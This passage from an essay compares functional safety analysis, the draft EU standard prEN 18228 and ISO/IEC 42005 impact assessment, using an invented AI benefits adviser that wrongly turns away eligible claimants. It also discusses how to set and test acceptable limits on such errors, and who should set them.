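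Khlaaf also insists on a separate assessment for each intended use because, in her view, a general model has too many applications to assess all at once. She borrows a concept from automated driving, the operational design domain, which describes the conditions a system is meant to work in. For the benefits adviser, it might specify the benefits covered, the languages and the kinds of household. Analysts could then look for hazards in cases at the edge of that domain, such as a claimant who has just moved from another country.

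The table ranks severity, but analysts have to use their own judgment to apply it. It doesn't specify how many people count as "many", so one analyst might rate 50 wrongly refused claimants as critical and another as major. Khlaaf also says that estimating likelihood is an open problem and leaves it to further research.

A hazard's frequency rating also depends on whether its probability is measured per person or per year. In one of her examples, "occasional" means a probability between 0.001 and 0.1. If the adviser wrongly turns away 2% of eligible people, the probability for each person is 0.02, so the hazard is occasional. But if thousands of people ask each year, wrong refusals are practically certain every year, so the same hazard is frequent when measured per year.

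Obi and colleagues screen commands to a household robot for four types of hazard: physical, psychological, operational and consequential. Psychological hazards include fear, loss of dignity and "cognitive harm". Operational hazards arise when a task is beyond the robot's abilities, and consequential hazards arise when an action seems safe but leaves a danger behind, such as a box on the stairs. A language model checks for all four types at three levels, first in the command alone, then in the room, then in the available information about the user. It rates each hazard's severity from negligible to critical.

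The robot then follows fixed rules. It rejects a command if a hazard of high or critical severity can't be prevented, and asks a question if critical information is missing. If told to bring hot coffee to someone's daughter, it might first have to ask how old she is.

The rule about missing information would suit the benefits adviser, which could refuse to answer until it had the household's income. The severity ratings are less dependable because a language model assigns them. In the test on car hazards, models did poorly at rating the hazards even on a scale that engineers have used for years.

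### The adviser in a functional safety analysis

The following figures for the adviser are invented.

| Step | Assumption | People per year |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible people ask the adviser | | 60,000 |
| The adviser tells them they don't qualify | 2% | 1,200 |
| They believe it and don't apply | half | 600 |
| They fall ill because they can't afford heating or medicine | 1 in 600 | 1 |

A functional safety analysis is difficult to begin because there is no equipment under control. If the analysts treated the adviser as the source of danger anyway, they would count one case of harm a year, the illness. They would not count the losses of the other 599 people, because those are purely financial.

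If the agency will tolerate one such illness every 10 years, it has to reduce the risk by a factor of 10. That is just below the SIL scale, so the analysis would not call for even a SIL 1 function.

It could also lead the agency to choose the wrong measure, such as sending everyone who mentions a health problem to a caseworker. If 30 of the 600 people mention one, and these 30 account for nine-tenths of the expected illness, the agency would meet its target, but 570 people a year would still lose their benefit.

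The failure here comes from a definition of harm that leaves out almost everyone affected, not from the method. Analysts using STPA could list "eligible people lose money" as a loss and trace how it happens.

### The same adviser under prEN 18228

Under prEN 18228, all 600 people count, including those who never learn of the mistake. The provider, meaning the organization that develops the adviser or puts it into service under its own name, would go through roughly these steps:

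1. Describe the intended purpose and the foreseeable misuse. The agency may intend the answers only as a guide, but many people will treat "you don't qualify" as a decision.
2. Identify hazards and the situations in which they reach people. One hazard is an out-of-date income limit, and another is a model that confuses having a job with having too much income.
3. Estimate the probability and severity of each harm.
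4. Compare the risk with criteria for what is acceptable.
5. Reduce the risk, check that the measures work, and judge what remains.
6. Keep collecting information once the adviser is in use.

To judge severity, the provider would have to consider that an extra €200 a month may be a tenth of one family's income and a third of another's, and that children bear part of the loss. It would also have to consider that if the agency pays only three months of arrears, anyone who finds out later can't recover the rest.

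When harm is irreversible, CEN requires providers to keep logs until people can identify the harm and attribute it. If the woman learns two years later that she qualified, the record of her conversation should still exist.

The fourth step is the weakest because the draft requires the provider to set objective criteria "but does not specify acceptable risk levels". A provider might let the adviser wrongly turn away at most 0.1% of eligible people, which would reduce the number who give up from 600 to 30 a year. Testers could be 95% confident that the adviser meets this limit if they gave it 3,000 realistic cases of eligible people and it wrongly refused none.

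One way to do this is to use the language model for the questions and ordinary software to apply the income rule. Another is to prevent the adviser from telling anyone they don't qualify, so that it can only invite them to apply. That would nearly eliminate wrong refusals, but caseworkers would receive more applications from people who don't qualify, and people with valid claims might wait longer for their money.

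For controls that protect rights, CEN-CENELEC's examples of verification include consulting affected people, testing in real conditions and asking independent experts. Claimants who are consulted might point out that the adviser's polite "unfortunately" sounds final, which 3,000 test cases would not reveal.

The three methods would treat the adviser very differently:

| | Functional safety analysis | prEN 18228 | Impact assessment under ISO/IEC 42005 |
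|---|---|---|---|
| People counted as harmed each year | 1 | 600 | 600, alongside the people who benefit |
| Severity | a scale for injuries | several factors and no formula | the assessor's judgment |
| Target | a tolerable frequency of illness | a limit that the provider sets | none required |
| Likely result | extra care for people who are ill | a tested limit on wrong refusals | a record of effects, with recommendations |

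The middle column applies only if the adviser counts as high-risk. The Act's high-risk list includes AI that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits. An agency might argue that its adviser only gives information and that caseworkers do the evaluating. Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act* (2026) introduces the Commission's draft guidelines on such questions. A general chatbot that gives the woman the same wrong answer on her phone would probably fall outside the list, because nobody provided it for that purpose.

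### What the wider definition costs

The obvious objection to prEN 18228 is that it gives up measurable targets, though it differs less from IEC 61508 than this suggests, since IEC 61508 also lets the tank's owner choose how much risk to tolerate. IEC 61508 then translates that choice into a safety integrity level (SIL) with specific requirements. prEN 18228 has no such scale, so a provider that adopts a strict limit gets no agreed list of techniques for meeting it.

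Losing agreement on severity is a bigger problem. Engineers at different companies will put a fatal crash in the same class, but they may disagree about a lost rent supplement. Suppose one provider calls that loss a moderate harm because the agency could in theory repay it. The provider accepts 1% wrong refusals, arguing that human caseworkers make more mistakes. Another provider calls the loss serious and accepts 0.1%. Both might follow the standard, yet the first provider's adviser would turn away ten times as many eligible people. The first provider also saves money on testing, so competition may favor the looser limit.

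A wider definition of harm makes risk harder to measure, but how much harder depends on the harm. A refused benefit can be measured in euros and a wrongful arrest in days. The agency could compare its logs with later awards and count real mistakes within months, whereas a plant operator may have to wait decades for enough tank explosions to check its estimate. Loss of dignity or trust is much harder to count, and for these harms the wider definition may produce little more than a written description.

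Every agency already refuses some valid claims by mistake. Some people will object to setting any acceptable rate for these mistakes, because it seems wrong to say that refusing a benefit to one in 1,000 people legally entitled to it is fine. But an explicit limit gives claimants something to challenge and the agency something to test, as long as it doesn't replace the individual's right to have the mistake corrected.

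The larger problem is who sets the limit. Public authorities set the maximum rate of misleading information for aircraft guidance, and manufacturers cannot choose a looser one. A benefits ministry could likewise publish a maximum rate of wrong refusals for every adviser, and a severity scale for lost income. That would supply much of what the general standard leaves out, though only for one kind of harm at a time.

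The people who write the standards also shape these choices, often out of public view. In *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on November 27, European Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho called for more openness about how the standards bodies work. Claimants have a direct interest in this because a committee's examples of "severe" and "acceptable" may guide every provider that must choose its own limit.
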